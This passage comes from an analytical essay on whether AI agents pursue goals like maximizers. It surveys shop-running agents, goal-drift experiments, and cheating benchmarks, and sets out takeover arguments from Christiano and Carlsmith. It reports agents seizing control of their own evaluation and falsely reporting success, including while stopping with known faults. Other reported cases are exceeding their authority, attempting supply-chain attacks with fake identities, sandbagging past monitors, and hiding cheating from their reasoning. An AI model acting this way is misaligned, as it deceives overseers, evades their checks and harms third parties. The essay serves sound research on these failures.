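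It is harder to say what the agents would have done with more at stake. The agreement under which Wijk and colleagues examined the Hugging Face attack did not cover whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances, or whether particular training runs caused the behavior. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of this kind to cover both questions.

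## Agents that stop early, give way or lose the goal

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face went on working after they had the answer. Many other agents do less than they could. They stop with time to spare, give way when someone pushes back, or lose track of what they were doing. A competent paperclip maximizer would avoid such lax pursuit, which would leave it with fewer paperclips. Lax pursuit is therefore evidence against the view that agents maximize their goals, but it supports the rival view, that agents read goals as people do, only if the agent held back for the right reason.

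### A shopkeeper that passed up easy money

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, called Claudius, was instructed to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, order stock, set prices and chat with its customers, who were Anthropic staff.

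One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online. Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It only once raised a price because of high demand, by 45 cents. It also kept selling Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. Its worst loss came from the tungsten cubes, which it priced without checking what they cost.

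Claudius also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers, so in effect it had cut its prices by a quarter. For example, a snack bought for $2.40 and priced at $3 would sell for $2.25, a loss of 15 cents. When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius agreed and announced it would get rid of discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

Anthropic's December 2025 follow-up post, *Project Vend*, describes what changed when newer models took over. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also put it under an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and Anthropic thinks the procedures helped far more than the chief executive did. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash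 refused more than 100 requests for leniency toward customers but approved about eight times as many.

Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. The numbers fit this explanation. Once Claudius knew what each item cost, it corrected the prices it had set out of ignorance, but customers still got money back in other ways. However, Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts over the same period, and its staff were getting tired of asking for deals, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

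Andon Labs has since opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, which it gave $100,000 and a company credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day and had to find a worker at the last minute, SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports. By September the shop was losing money, but its founders had never expected it to be lucrative, so the losses are weak evidence about how hard Luna was trying.

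### Four reasons for doing less

Suppose an agent has to put 100 clips in the drawer and leaves it with 60. The shortfall could have at least four explanations.

| Explanation | What happened | What would probably change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It couldn't find a supplier for the rest | Better tools or a more capable model |
| Deliberate restraint | It saw that buying more would use up money meant for something else, and told the manager | A bigger budget, or a more urgent need for clips |
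| Trained deference | A colleague asked it to stop, and it had learned to go along with people | Nobody asking |
| Drift | After weeks of other orders, it lost track of the clips | A reminder, or a shorter history |

Only restraint, where the agent stops because of what the goal is for, supports the claim that agents read goals as people do. A maximizer with poor skills or a poor memory would also leave too few paperclips in the drawer.

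Deference is harder to classify, since people also give way to one another. But a human manager with orders to make a profit would refund a customer who had received the wrong item and refuse one who only asked nicely. Claudius often didn't make that distinction, so it seems to have set the goal aside rather than interpreted it sensibly. An agent that always gives way to the person it is talking to might instead be maximizing that person's approval.

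### Trading under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep a goal while their surroundings push them towards another. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund, one quarter at a time, and was instructed to pursue a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. It then received news stories about rivals making more money, or emails from stakeholders who wanted higher profits. None of these messages directly ordered it to change its goal.

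The researchers sorted the stocks into those that suited the assigned goal and those that suited the competing one. They measured drift by comparing the share of its budget that an agent put into suitable stocks with and without pressure:

$$\text{drift} = \max\left(0,\; \phi_{\text{without pressure}} - \phi_{\text{with pressure}}\right)$$

If an agent normally puts 80% of its budget into low-emission companies but only 60% when the emails arrive, its drift is 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

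When the goal was stated plainly, all four models drifted from it, whether it was low emissions or profit. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit, where the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift sharply. Messages caused the most drift when they appealed to the models' training, for example by arguing that a change of strategy would help pension funds.

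Some of this may not be drift. A human fund manager who was told to maximize profits, then heard from many stakeholders worried about emissions, might reasonably conclude that the fund's owners wanted something more balanced. The score can't distinguish that judgment from giving in.

This excuse is weaker in a second experiment. The agent first had to pursue profit as a step towards its real goal of low emissions, and then switch back. Its instructions explicitly told it to sell its high-emission stocks after the switch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, even when the profit phase had lasted 64 quarters and filled over 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. The models were generally worse at selling stocks they already held than at not buying more of the same kind. When the models were asked about their goals at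 the end of the hardest runs, GPT-4o mini usually named one that resembled the competing goal, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a meaningless message of the same length. The agents drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main problem. Agents did drift when their own past replies were replaced with random strings, and they drifted more as the number of replies grew. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behavior, much like the small models that kept eating more at every step. But most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call it only suggestive.

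Drift counts against Bostrom's argument that a system will protect its top goal, at least when that goal is given in a prompt. But it doesn't make agents harmless. GPT-4o mini kept pursuing its temporary goal of making money when it should have stopped. If a more capable agent did something similar, it could end up maximizing a goal that was meant to be limited. The four models are old, and Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare newer ones, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did almost perfectly when it had to switch goals.

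### Skills that go unused

To separate inability from the other explanations, one has to know what the agent could have done. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure compares an agent's average result with two others, the result of acting at random and the result it would get by using its skills fully:

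$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual} - \text{random}}{\text{full use of skills} - \text{random}}$$

In one task, a model has to choose two of several blocks to build the tallest possible tower. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10% per measurement.

1. Ask the model, as a separate task, to work out the height of a single block, and record its errors.
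2. Simulate many towers in which the model chooses blocks with errors of that size. Suppose these towers average 17 cm.
3. Work out the average for two blocks chosen at random, which is 15 cm.
4. Let the model do the whole task. If its towers average 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does its best, so a low score doesn't simply reflect low ability.

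Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, though even they seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that required measuring. Every model measured each block less often when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, and three of the readings fell between 9.6 and 10.3 cm. The error was about 1 cm, so those readings couldn't establish which block was tallest. Averaging four readings of each block would have halved the error. The model wrote that it should probably take more measurements but didn't, and it built towers that were less even than they could have been.

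The model could measure well when that was its only job, so this doesn't look like inability. It isn't clearly restraint either, because Gemini 1.5 Pro recognized that it needed more readings and didn't take them, without concluding that they weren't worth the trouble. Everitt and colleagues do point out that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly, and a person would also put limited effort into stacking toy blocks. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results but left them well below what its skills allowed.

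Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the two most goal-directed models in this test, also ran Anthropic's shop. It had no customers pleading with it when it stacked blocks, so the contrast is further evidence that deference caused some of the shop's problems. However, running a shop for a month is also much harder than stacking blocks.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behavior and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. The model had to move through grids with walls to reach a goal square. It could see the whole grid, and did worse as the grids got bigger and more like mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

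A useless key did sometimes distract the model. When the grid held a key that opened a door on the way to the goal, the model always fetched it. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. This agent usually collected only the keys it needed, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini predicted, but not always. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from games to associate keys with progress.

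They also trained a small program to read the model's internal activity and reconstruct where the model seemed to place the walls, the goal and itself. The resulting map was right for roughly 70% of squares. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were the best moves on this map, so the model may have been heading sensibly for the goal's position on its own internal map.

Some of that agreement must be luck, since there are only four possible moves and two are often equally good. Changing the model's activity at a single layer also failed to change its moves, so the model may not use the map to choose them. Still, the method can give evidence that a mistake came from inability when the model's behavior alone would suggest carelessness.

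### Stopping too soon and too late

The clearest recent measurements of when agents stop come from coding agents. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested whether agents could keep building on their own code over many steps, and classified 2,157 of their final reports. In 52% of the steps that failed, the agent reported the work as complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it listed failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.

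Agents also reported completion without mentioning any problems in 73% of the steps that passed. If half of 200 steps passed, 73 of these reports would be true and 52 false, so such a report would be right only about 58% of the time. The two Claude models in the study reported gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, compared with at most 37% for the other models, but they also stopped with time left.

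The 52% and the 26% probably have different causes. Agents usually stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, so many of those that claimed success may have believed it. If so, their failure was a kind of inability, because they didn't notice what was missing. The agents that listed the faults knew the work was unfinished. A person with an hour left and a list of known faults would normally start fixing them, unless they judged that they couldn't.

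Agents that do tasks other than coding also falsely report success. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studied agents that act in simulated physical environments. Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of the false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress at all. Other models reached the goal but failed to report it. Newer models may be better at recognizing success. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents write code to control a robot, GPT-6 Astra correctly claimed success in 54 of 55 successful attempts, and Claude Opus 5 in 36 of 37. These figures don't cover claims of success after a failure, which are the more worrying mistake.

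Agents also stop too late. *Termination Lag* (2026) measured how long coding agents kept working after they first produced a correct repair. In successful runs in its main tests, a median of 35 to 60% of the steps came after the first correct version. The agents spent most of these steps checking and exploring, and sometimes broke the repair. This resembles Bostrom's AI recounting its paperclips, but the agents nearly always stopped on their own. They could not be sure the repair was right, so some checking was sensible.

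An agent may also stop to ask for permission that it already has. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent built on Qwen3.7-Max that had to carry out a whole project by itself. It wrote a hypothesis in about 65 seconds, announced that it was ready for the next instruction, and ended its run with no experiment and a score of zero. This looks like trained deference, since an assistant in a conversation is right to pause and let the user respond. We can't tell from a single run how common the fault is.

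In other cases, an agent should ask for help. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took repair tasks that agents could solve and added obstacles that only someone else could remove. Evidence of the obstacle usually appeared within a few steps, but agents rarely acted on it. They kept trying, attempted unwanted workarounds, or falsely claimed success. Giving them a tool for handing the problem to a person reduced the share of runs that used up the whole budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. A maximizer with any chance of success left would have little use for such a tool, so the result is some of the better evidence for restraint, although some models ignored the tool and needed an outside monitor.

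### Lax and overreaching at once

Claudius, the shopkeeper that had trouble refusing refunds, also went beyond its authority. When an employee reported shoplifting, it offered that person a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It had no power to hire anyone, and it backed down when someone pointed this out. Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to sell stocks it should not have held in the trading simulation, but in the simulated vending business it threatened a supplier with legal action over goods that had already arrived.

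This mixture is hard to reconcile with the view that agents maximize their goals. An agent maximizing profit would have taken the $100 for the Irn-Bru. Defenders of this view can reply that the goal in the prompt is not the goal the system has. If training has taught a model to seek approval or a passing grade, it might please customers, cheat on tests and report unfinished work as done. This is a serious reply because it explains both kinds of failure with one aim. It explains less well why some agents list their own faults and then stop, since an honest list of faults is a poor way to win approval and doesn't raise the grade.

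The evidence doesn't fit the human-like reading much better. A person who understands a goal knows where to be strict and where to be flexible, and these agents often get this backwards. Claudius was flexible about prices, though setting them was its job, and bold about hiring, which was outside its job. The agents at Hugging Face ignored explicit limits to make sure they passed, while coding agents left explicit requirements unmet even though they had an hour left. As with the varied errors in the Hot Mess experiments, it is hard to see one steady interpretation of the goal behind this behavior.

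How an agent behaves seems to depend largely on what it is dealing with at the time, such as a friendly customer, a scoring program or a long record of its own replies. Easygoing behavior in one setting therefore doesn't reliably show how the same agent will behave in another. An agent that yields easily may let people switch it off, but it may also yield to the wrong people. During a vote on what to call the AI chief executive, Anthropic's staff persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that a large group had voted for a name suggested by an employee called Mihir. Claudius then announced that Mihir himself was in charge of the business, and the people running the experiment had to take back control.

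## Does present behaviour predict more capable systems?

People who worry about paperclip maximizers mostly worry about systems that nobody has built yet. Several of them argue that the mild or muddled behaviour of today's agents is a poor guide to what those systems will do. An AI shopkeeper that hands over its business because of a made-up vote does not threaten the planet, but on this view that is little evidence about more capable systems.

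### Why mild behavior might not last

In 2023 Soares argued that being good at long tasks goes together with behaving as if one wants things. He used "wants" in a purely behavioral sense, meaning that a system keeps steering towards an outcome when something gets in the way. Suppose an agent has to keep an office supplied for a year. Its supplier goes bankrupt, the budget code changes and the delivery entrance closes for repairs. No list of instructions covers all this, so the agent succeeds only if it keeps finding new ways to get supplies. On this view, the agents that panicked over a late delivery did not steer persistently towards a goal, which made them both bad at their jobs and harmless.

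This is a convincing argument that more capable agents will be persistent, but a less convincing one that they will pursue their goals without limits. A good purchasing manager also works around obstacles, but doesn't steal supplies.

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that what a trained system ends up wanting may be only loosely related to what its training rewarded. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for finding calories, but people now buy sucralose, which tastes sweet and has almost none. They also argue that developers can test their methods only on AI too weak to take over, and then have to rely on those methods for AI that could. If they are right, a clean record so far is weak evidence, because all of it comes from systems that people could still correct. But they also cite present behavior, including a hacking test in which OpenAI's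 o1 got a flag by finding its own way to start a server that had failed to start.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns the way brains do, thinks language models behave as decently as they do because most of their abilities come from imitating people. He expects more powerful systems to learn mainly which actions achieve a goal, and doubts that they would behave as decently.

Part of that change has already happened inside language models. On a podcast quoted by the Hindustan Times, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner said that companies now train models on tens of thousands of tasks that a program can check. That is too many to inspect for loopholes, so a model that games a check gets the same reinforcement as one that does the work. She said companies also train for persistence, and concluded that a very persistent system with a task it can't do will look for ways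 to cheat.

Cohen (2026) argues in *The loss of control of AI* that an agent trained to maximize its long-term reward has an incentive to secure complete control over that reward if it can confidently do so, which means blocking human control. His remedies include agents that imitate people and agents that care only about the near future, though he thinks such remedies unavoidably make agents somewhat less capable. The argument applies to an agent that has come to want reward for its own sake, and training by reward doesn't guarantee that.

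Herd's worry applies even if training doesn't change. He imagines a helpful, honest agent with a long-term memory and enough skill to work for days. To do a job well, it has to ask what each subgoal is for, and it may go on to ask why it follows users' goals at all. Herd doesn't claim to know what it would conclude, but he thinks the conclusion could stay in its memory and affect everything it does afterwards. One reader objected that developers have trained models so thoroughly to follow instructions that reasoning won't undo it, just as thinking about thirst doesn't stop anyone being thirsty. Herd answered that hunger strikers have reasoned their way to a new top goal, and some have died for it. In 2025, he knew of no experiment that had tested the idea directly.

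### Christiano's lectures on high scores

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave three public lectures in Toronto, speaking only for himself. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By this he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

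His argument differs from the others because it starts from what agents already do. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Current training produces models that want high scores, and they increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them.
2. When developers penalize the cheating they notice, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.
3. On a hard enough task, the surest way to a high score is to take control of the scoring.
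4. People would take that control back if they found out, so a capable system has a reason to hide what it did or to make itself impossible to stop.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached the third step, since they ended up controlling the computers that ran their own evaluation. In Christiano's view, they followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that they didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he said that such events had so far caused "very small-scale harms", but that more powerful systems trained on a broader range of tasks might cause irreversible ones.

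The paperclip argument becomes relevant again at the fourth step. A model whose goal is a high score on one task has an achievement goal, which ends once the score is recorded. After that, holding on to the computers gains it nothing, unless it predicts that someone might change the score later. In that case, like Bostrom's AI, it can always become slightly more certain that it has succeeded. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, largely agrees with Christiano but lists several ways the story could end better. The AI might get its reward and not care about further control, it might hold back because of the risks, or people might notice in time. He suspects that many people don't believe an incident like this could snowball.

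Christiano says his probabilities are subjective opinions. He would put the chance of a takeover at about even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, though he expects them to be more careful. In September, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. On the podcast in November, he said the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%. His estimate rose mainly because he had come to expect faster AI progress, after a month of unusual advances in mathematics and a report that the pace of AI development had roughly doubled. He had no comparable new evidence that agents want more than a score, so the rise depends heavily on the argument above.

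### Carlsmith's conditions for seeking power

Carlsmith gives a more careful account of what has to change before an agent that cheats on a test becomes one that tries to take power. He lists conditions that must all hold at once and says which of them he expects by default.

| Condition | What it requires | Does he expect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The agent can search for plans, compare them and carry them out | Yes, because useful agents need it |
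| Planning in charge | Its plans determine what it does in this case | Yes |
| Follow-through | It doesn't drop the plan halfway for something else | Yes |
| Awareness of the option | It considers a plan that involves seizing power | Probably, since able planners search widely |
| Caring about outcomes | At least part of what moves it concerns results in the world | Yes |
| A long enough view | It cares about a period long enough to gain power and use it | Harder to say, as many tasks are short |
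| Incentives | Seizing power looks better to it than its best alternative, all things considered | Much less clear |

The early shopkeeping agents failed to follow through. The Hugging Face agents met most of the first five conditions for a few days, but their goal would have ended with the test. This gives some support both to the view that present agents are safer partly because they are less competent and to the view that their goals are small.

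Most of Carlsmith's essay concerns the last condition, which he thinks people often pass over by saying that power is useful for almost any goal. He compares the agent to an employee who could hack the payroll for $10 million. Whether she does it depends on how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, how likely she is to succeed, and how content she is with her job. He doesn't write this as a formula, but a simple version would be

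$$p\,(A - I) - (1-p)\,F > S$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $A$ the value of what the agent would gain, $I$ how much it minds what it would have to do, $F$ how bad failure would be, and $S$ the value of its best honest option.

Suppose an agent has to deliver 100 paperclips and could get them by using a stolen password. Delivering them is worth 1 to the agent. It minds the theft a little ($I$ = 0.05), and getting caught would be as bad as delivering the clips would be good ($F$ = 1). If the honest route has a 90% chance of success, $S$ is 0.9, and the agent steals only if its chance of getting away with it is above 97%. If the honest route can't work, $S$ is 0 and the threshold drops to about 51%. That fits ExploitGym, where agents used their shared board almost entirely to discuss tasks that models had never solved.

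The formula also shows how an agent's behavior can change while its character stays the same. A more capable agent has a higher chance $p$ of getting away with theft. An agent with a small dislike of stealing may behave well today, when $p$ is 50%, and steal next year, when $p$ is 99%. But an agent that dislikes stealing at least as much as it wants the clips won't steal at any $p$. If an agent behaves well when it would probably get caught, that doesn't show which kind it is.

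Carlsmith thinks the classic argument is easiest to make for an AI that could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Such an AI could ignore the risk of failure and would probably find a route that didn't violate its values, so even a slight advantage to having power would be enough reason to take over. For less powerful AIs, he thinks developers can work on both motives and options, just as people teach children that theft is wrong and also lock their doors.

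### Why it might last

Recent history gives some support to the view that present behaviour predicts the behaviour of more capable systems. Writers who said in 2025 that language models were not maximizers of any kind were describing much weaker systems than today's. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the best agents now do passable work on about a fifth of a set of real freelance jobs, up from 2.5% a year earlier, and Christiano put the figure at about 40% in November. Over the same period, the motives people could find in agents stayed recognizably human, such as pleasing customers, passing tests and following the crowd. The finding that errors vary more as models reason for longer is also weak evidence against the idea that agents have a single hidden aim that becomes clearer as they grow more skilled.

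Leading models from the same period overreach at very different rates. CheatBench, a new test from the Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take improper shortcuts. IT Brew reports that Claude Opus 5.5, one of the most capable models, cheats 11% of the time, against 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. This wide spread suggests that models' overreach depends heavily on choices developers make in training, and not only on their skill. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the benchmark, said that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the tendency.

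The economist Daron Acemoglu makes the fullest version of this argument in The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*. He thinks models cheat, flatter and show overconfidence because companies train them relentlessly on imperfect measures, such as user approval, simple task completion and benchmark scores. Each new round of training adjusts the whole model for one more narrow target and may distort it elsewhere in unpredictable ways. Acemoglu suspects that the Hugging Face agents are hard to steer and stop because capability was easier to improve than control, whereas most people think the agents want to take control from humans. He sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control. He recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and using models for one domain at a time.

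The evidence supports the diagnosis better than the remedy. OpenAI's scorer for ExploitGym was about as simple as a measure can be and covered a single domain, yet agents still cheated, partly because they believed it was more complicated. An agent without restraint is also dangerous whatever its goals, so the diagnosis is reassuring only if developers can fix that problem faster than capabilities improve.

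Some research suggests that repair is possible. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks it could find. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated on graded tasks of all kinds, but it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the internet unless the prompt said it would be graded and the grader was in plain view. Training on insecure code had made earlier models nasty in general, whereas here the damage was limited to situations that looked like tests. That is good news about the model's character, but much less good for agents at work, since an office task with a checklist and a deadline can look a lot like a test.

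The other is a method from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment in which models had to solve mathematics puzzles and could open an answer file they had been told to leave alone. Ordinary training taught them to look almost every time. Goodfire instead used a small detector that checks the model's internal activity for signs of cheating and lowers the reward when it finds them. Goodfire says this sharply reduces cheating, but it has tried the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. Christiano's second step applies here too, since a model might learn to cheat in ways the detector misses.

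### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

Both sides make claims about what happens as models improve, so the best evidence compares one generation with the next on the same test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published when the model was released in September, includes several such comparisons. Later that month, AISI (2026) reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other programs rely on. The Next Web gave the rates. In the table, lower is better.

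| Test | Who ran it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access error | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted shortcut during very hard hacking tasks | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work, such as an unauthorized purchase | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
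| Followed improper instructions found on a message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Attacked out-of-scope targets in a simulated supply chain, unasked | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The planted shortcut is the most relevant evidence on whether agents accept failure. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and put a second copy of the flag in a nearby part of the test system, where an agent could get it by breaking in. Astra never attacked the shortcut, even though it solved the assigned problem honestly in only 1.3% of runs. An agent that cared only about getting the flag would have tried the shortcut, unless it expected to be caught. OpenAI says it didn't build training tasks to resemble this test, although its training does penalize cheating elsewhere.

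This series is evidence against the idea that more capable models must overreach more. Astra is a much better hacker than the other model, and it was the first that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability. But the AISI result, the only one in the table from outside the company, suggests the opposite. OpenAI's card also includes tests by outsiders. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in these tests Astra created fake identities and sometimes continued after asking for permission and receiving no approval. Socket sells protection against such attacks, but it is describing OpenAI's own document.

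Rising skill may explain some of the AISI result. A supply-chain attack takes many difficult steps, and a model that gets stuck early may not count as having made one. If both models tried it in 30% of runs, and Sol succeeded in one attempt out of five while Astra nearly always succeeded, the rates would be about 6% and 29% even though both were equally inclined to attack. A test of whether agents want to overreach should therefore count attempts, as OpenAI's shortcut test does. More successful attacks still do more harm to the software's owner, whatever the cause. By the inequality above, we would also expect them to increase with skill in an agent with a small, fixed dislike of breaking rules.

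### The model that OpenAI held back

In the next comparison, the newer model did worse by OpenAI's own measures. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes inaccurately described what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this could be unsafe.

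The same model had become less likely to stop before completing a task, which OpenAI calls laziness. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope against letting it push through obstacles.

This is the best evidence for Soares's claim, because lax pursuit went down and overreach went up in one step. If the two always trade off, every agent good enough to finish long jobs will also be hard to keep within limits. But the trade-off isn't fixed, because Sol's successor had become better at staying within limits while also becoming more capable. OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the regression. If the cause turns out to be a batch of badly scored training tasks, that would support Acemoglu's account. OpenAI has published no rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, and the public account comes mainly from one newspaper interview, so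 the size of the regression can't be compared with that of the earlier improvement.

The company noticed the fault and gave up a planned launch, which is some evidence for the gradual approach that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, in which companies catch faults before the stakes rise. The company could do this because the model's failures were visible in testing.

### What the tests can miss

As in the summer's hacking tests, some protections were off in these comparisons: AISI left out the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, and OpenAI left out its system-wide safeguards. The resulting rates are more useful for predicting later systems than the rates customers will see, because they show what the model does without those protections. Even a written rule makes a large difference to some models. When OpenAI showed Sol the policy on when to ask users for confirmation, Sol's rate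 of unintended outcomes in office work fell from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate barely changed, from 3.4% to 3.0%, perhaps because it had already learned to follow the policy.

A worse problem is that some models notice when they are being tested. OpenAI revised its card six days after release to say that evaluation awareness limits what the good results show. Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its private reasoning, and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told Astra to underperform without the monitors noticing, it succeeded. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating had tried to cheat, and that the models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning or reliably admit it when asked.

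Some of the fall from 55.4% to zero could have happened because the model recognized that it was being tested. The published figures don't rule this out, but it can't be the full explanation, because the same model behaved badly in AISI's simulation, where suspicion should also have made it careful. A model that recognizes a simulation can also behave worse, as may have happened with the simulated vending machine customers, so a simulation can make a model look better or worse than it is.

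Harm can also rise while the rate of overreach falls. If a new model overreaches half as often but people give it four times as many tasks, the number of cases doubles, and each one may do more damage because the model is more skilled.

### What each side should expect next

People who doubt that present behaviour predicts more capable systems should expect overreach to return whenever agents take on longer and harder jobs, even after a fix that seemed to work. They should also expect fixes to reduce cheating that monitors can see more than cheating that is hidden from them. On this view the drive to overreach comes with skill, so the cheating rates of CheatBench's best models should rise towards those of its worst. At some point agents should also start doing things the Hugging Face agents didn't, such as keeping their access after securing the score or acting against people who could take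 that access away.

Those who think present behaviour is a fair guide should expect the reverse. Once developers fix the scoring, overreach should fall in outsiders' tests as well as the developers' own, and stay down as tasks get longer. Differences between companies should persist as long as their training differs. Cheating should still depend on cues such as a visible grader or an impossible task, and agents that have finished a task should leave any remaining money and access unused.

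The first group risks explaining away any amount of good behaviour, because people could still have corrected every system that has behaved well so far. Christiano's version is easier to test than most because he specifies which steps come next. The second group can also explain away too much, by attributing each new incident to another badly designed measure.

No one has yet run the test that would best separate the two sides. It would give successive models a task they can finish early, a large budget and an open route to the scoring system, then count how often they try to use the remaining budget or that route after they have good evidence that they have passed. Astra left the shortcut alone when it was failing. It is not yet known whether Astra, or the model after it, would also leave the shortcut alone when using it could make a pass more certain.
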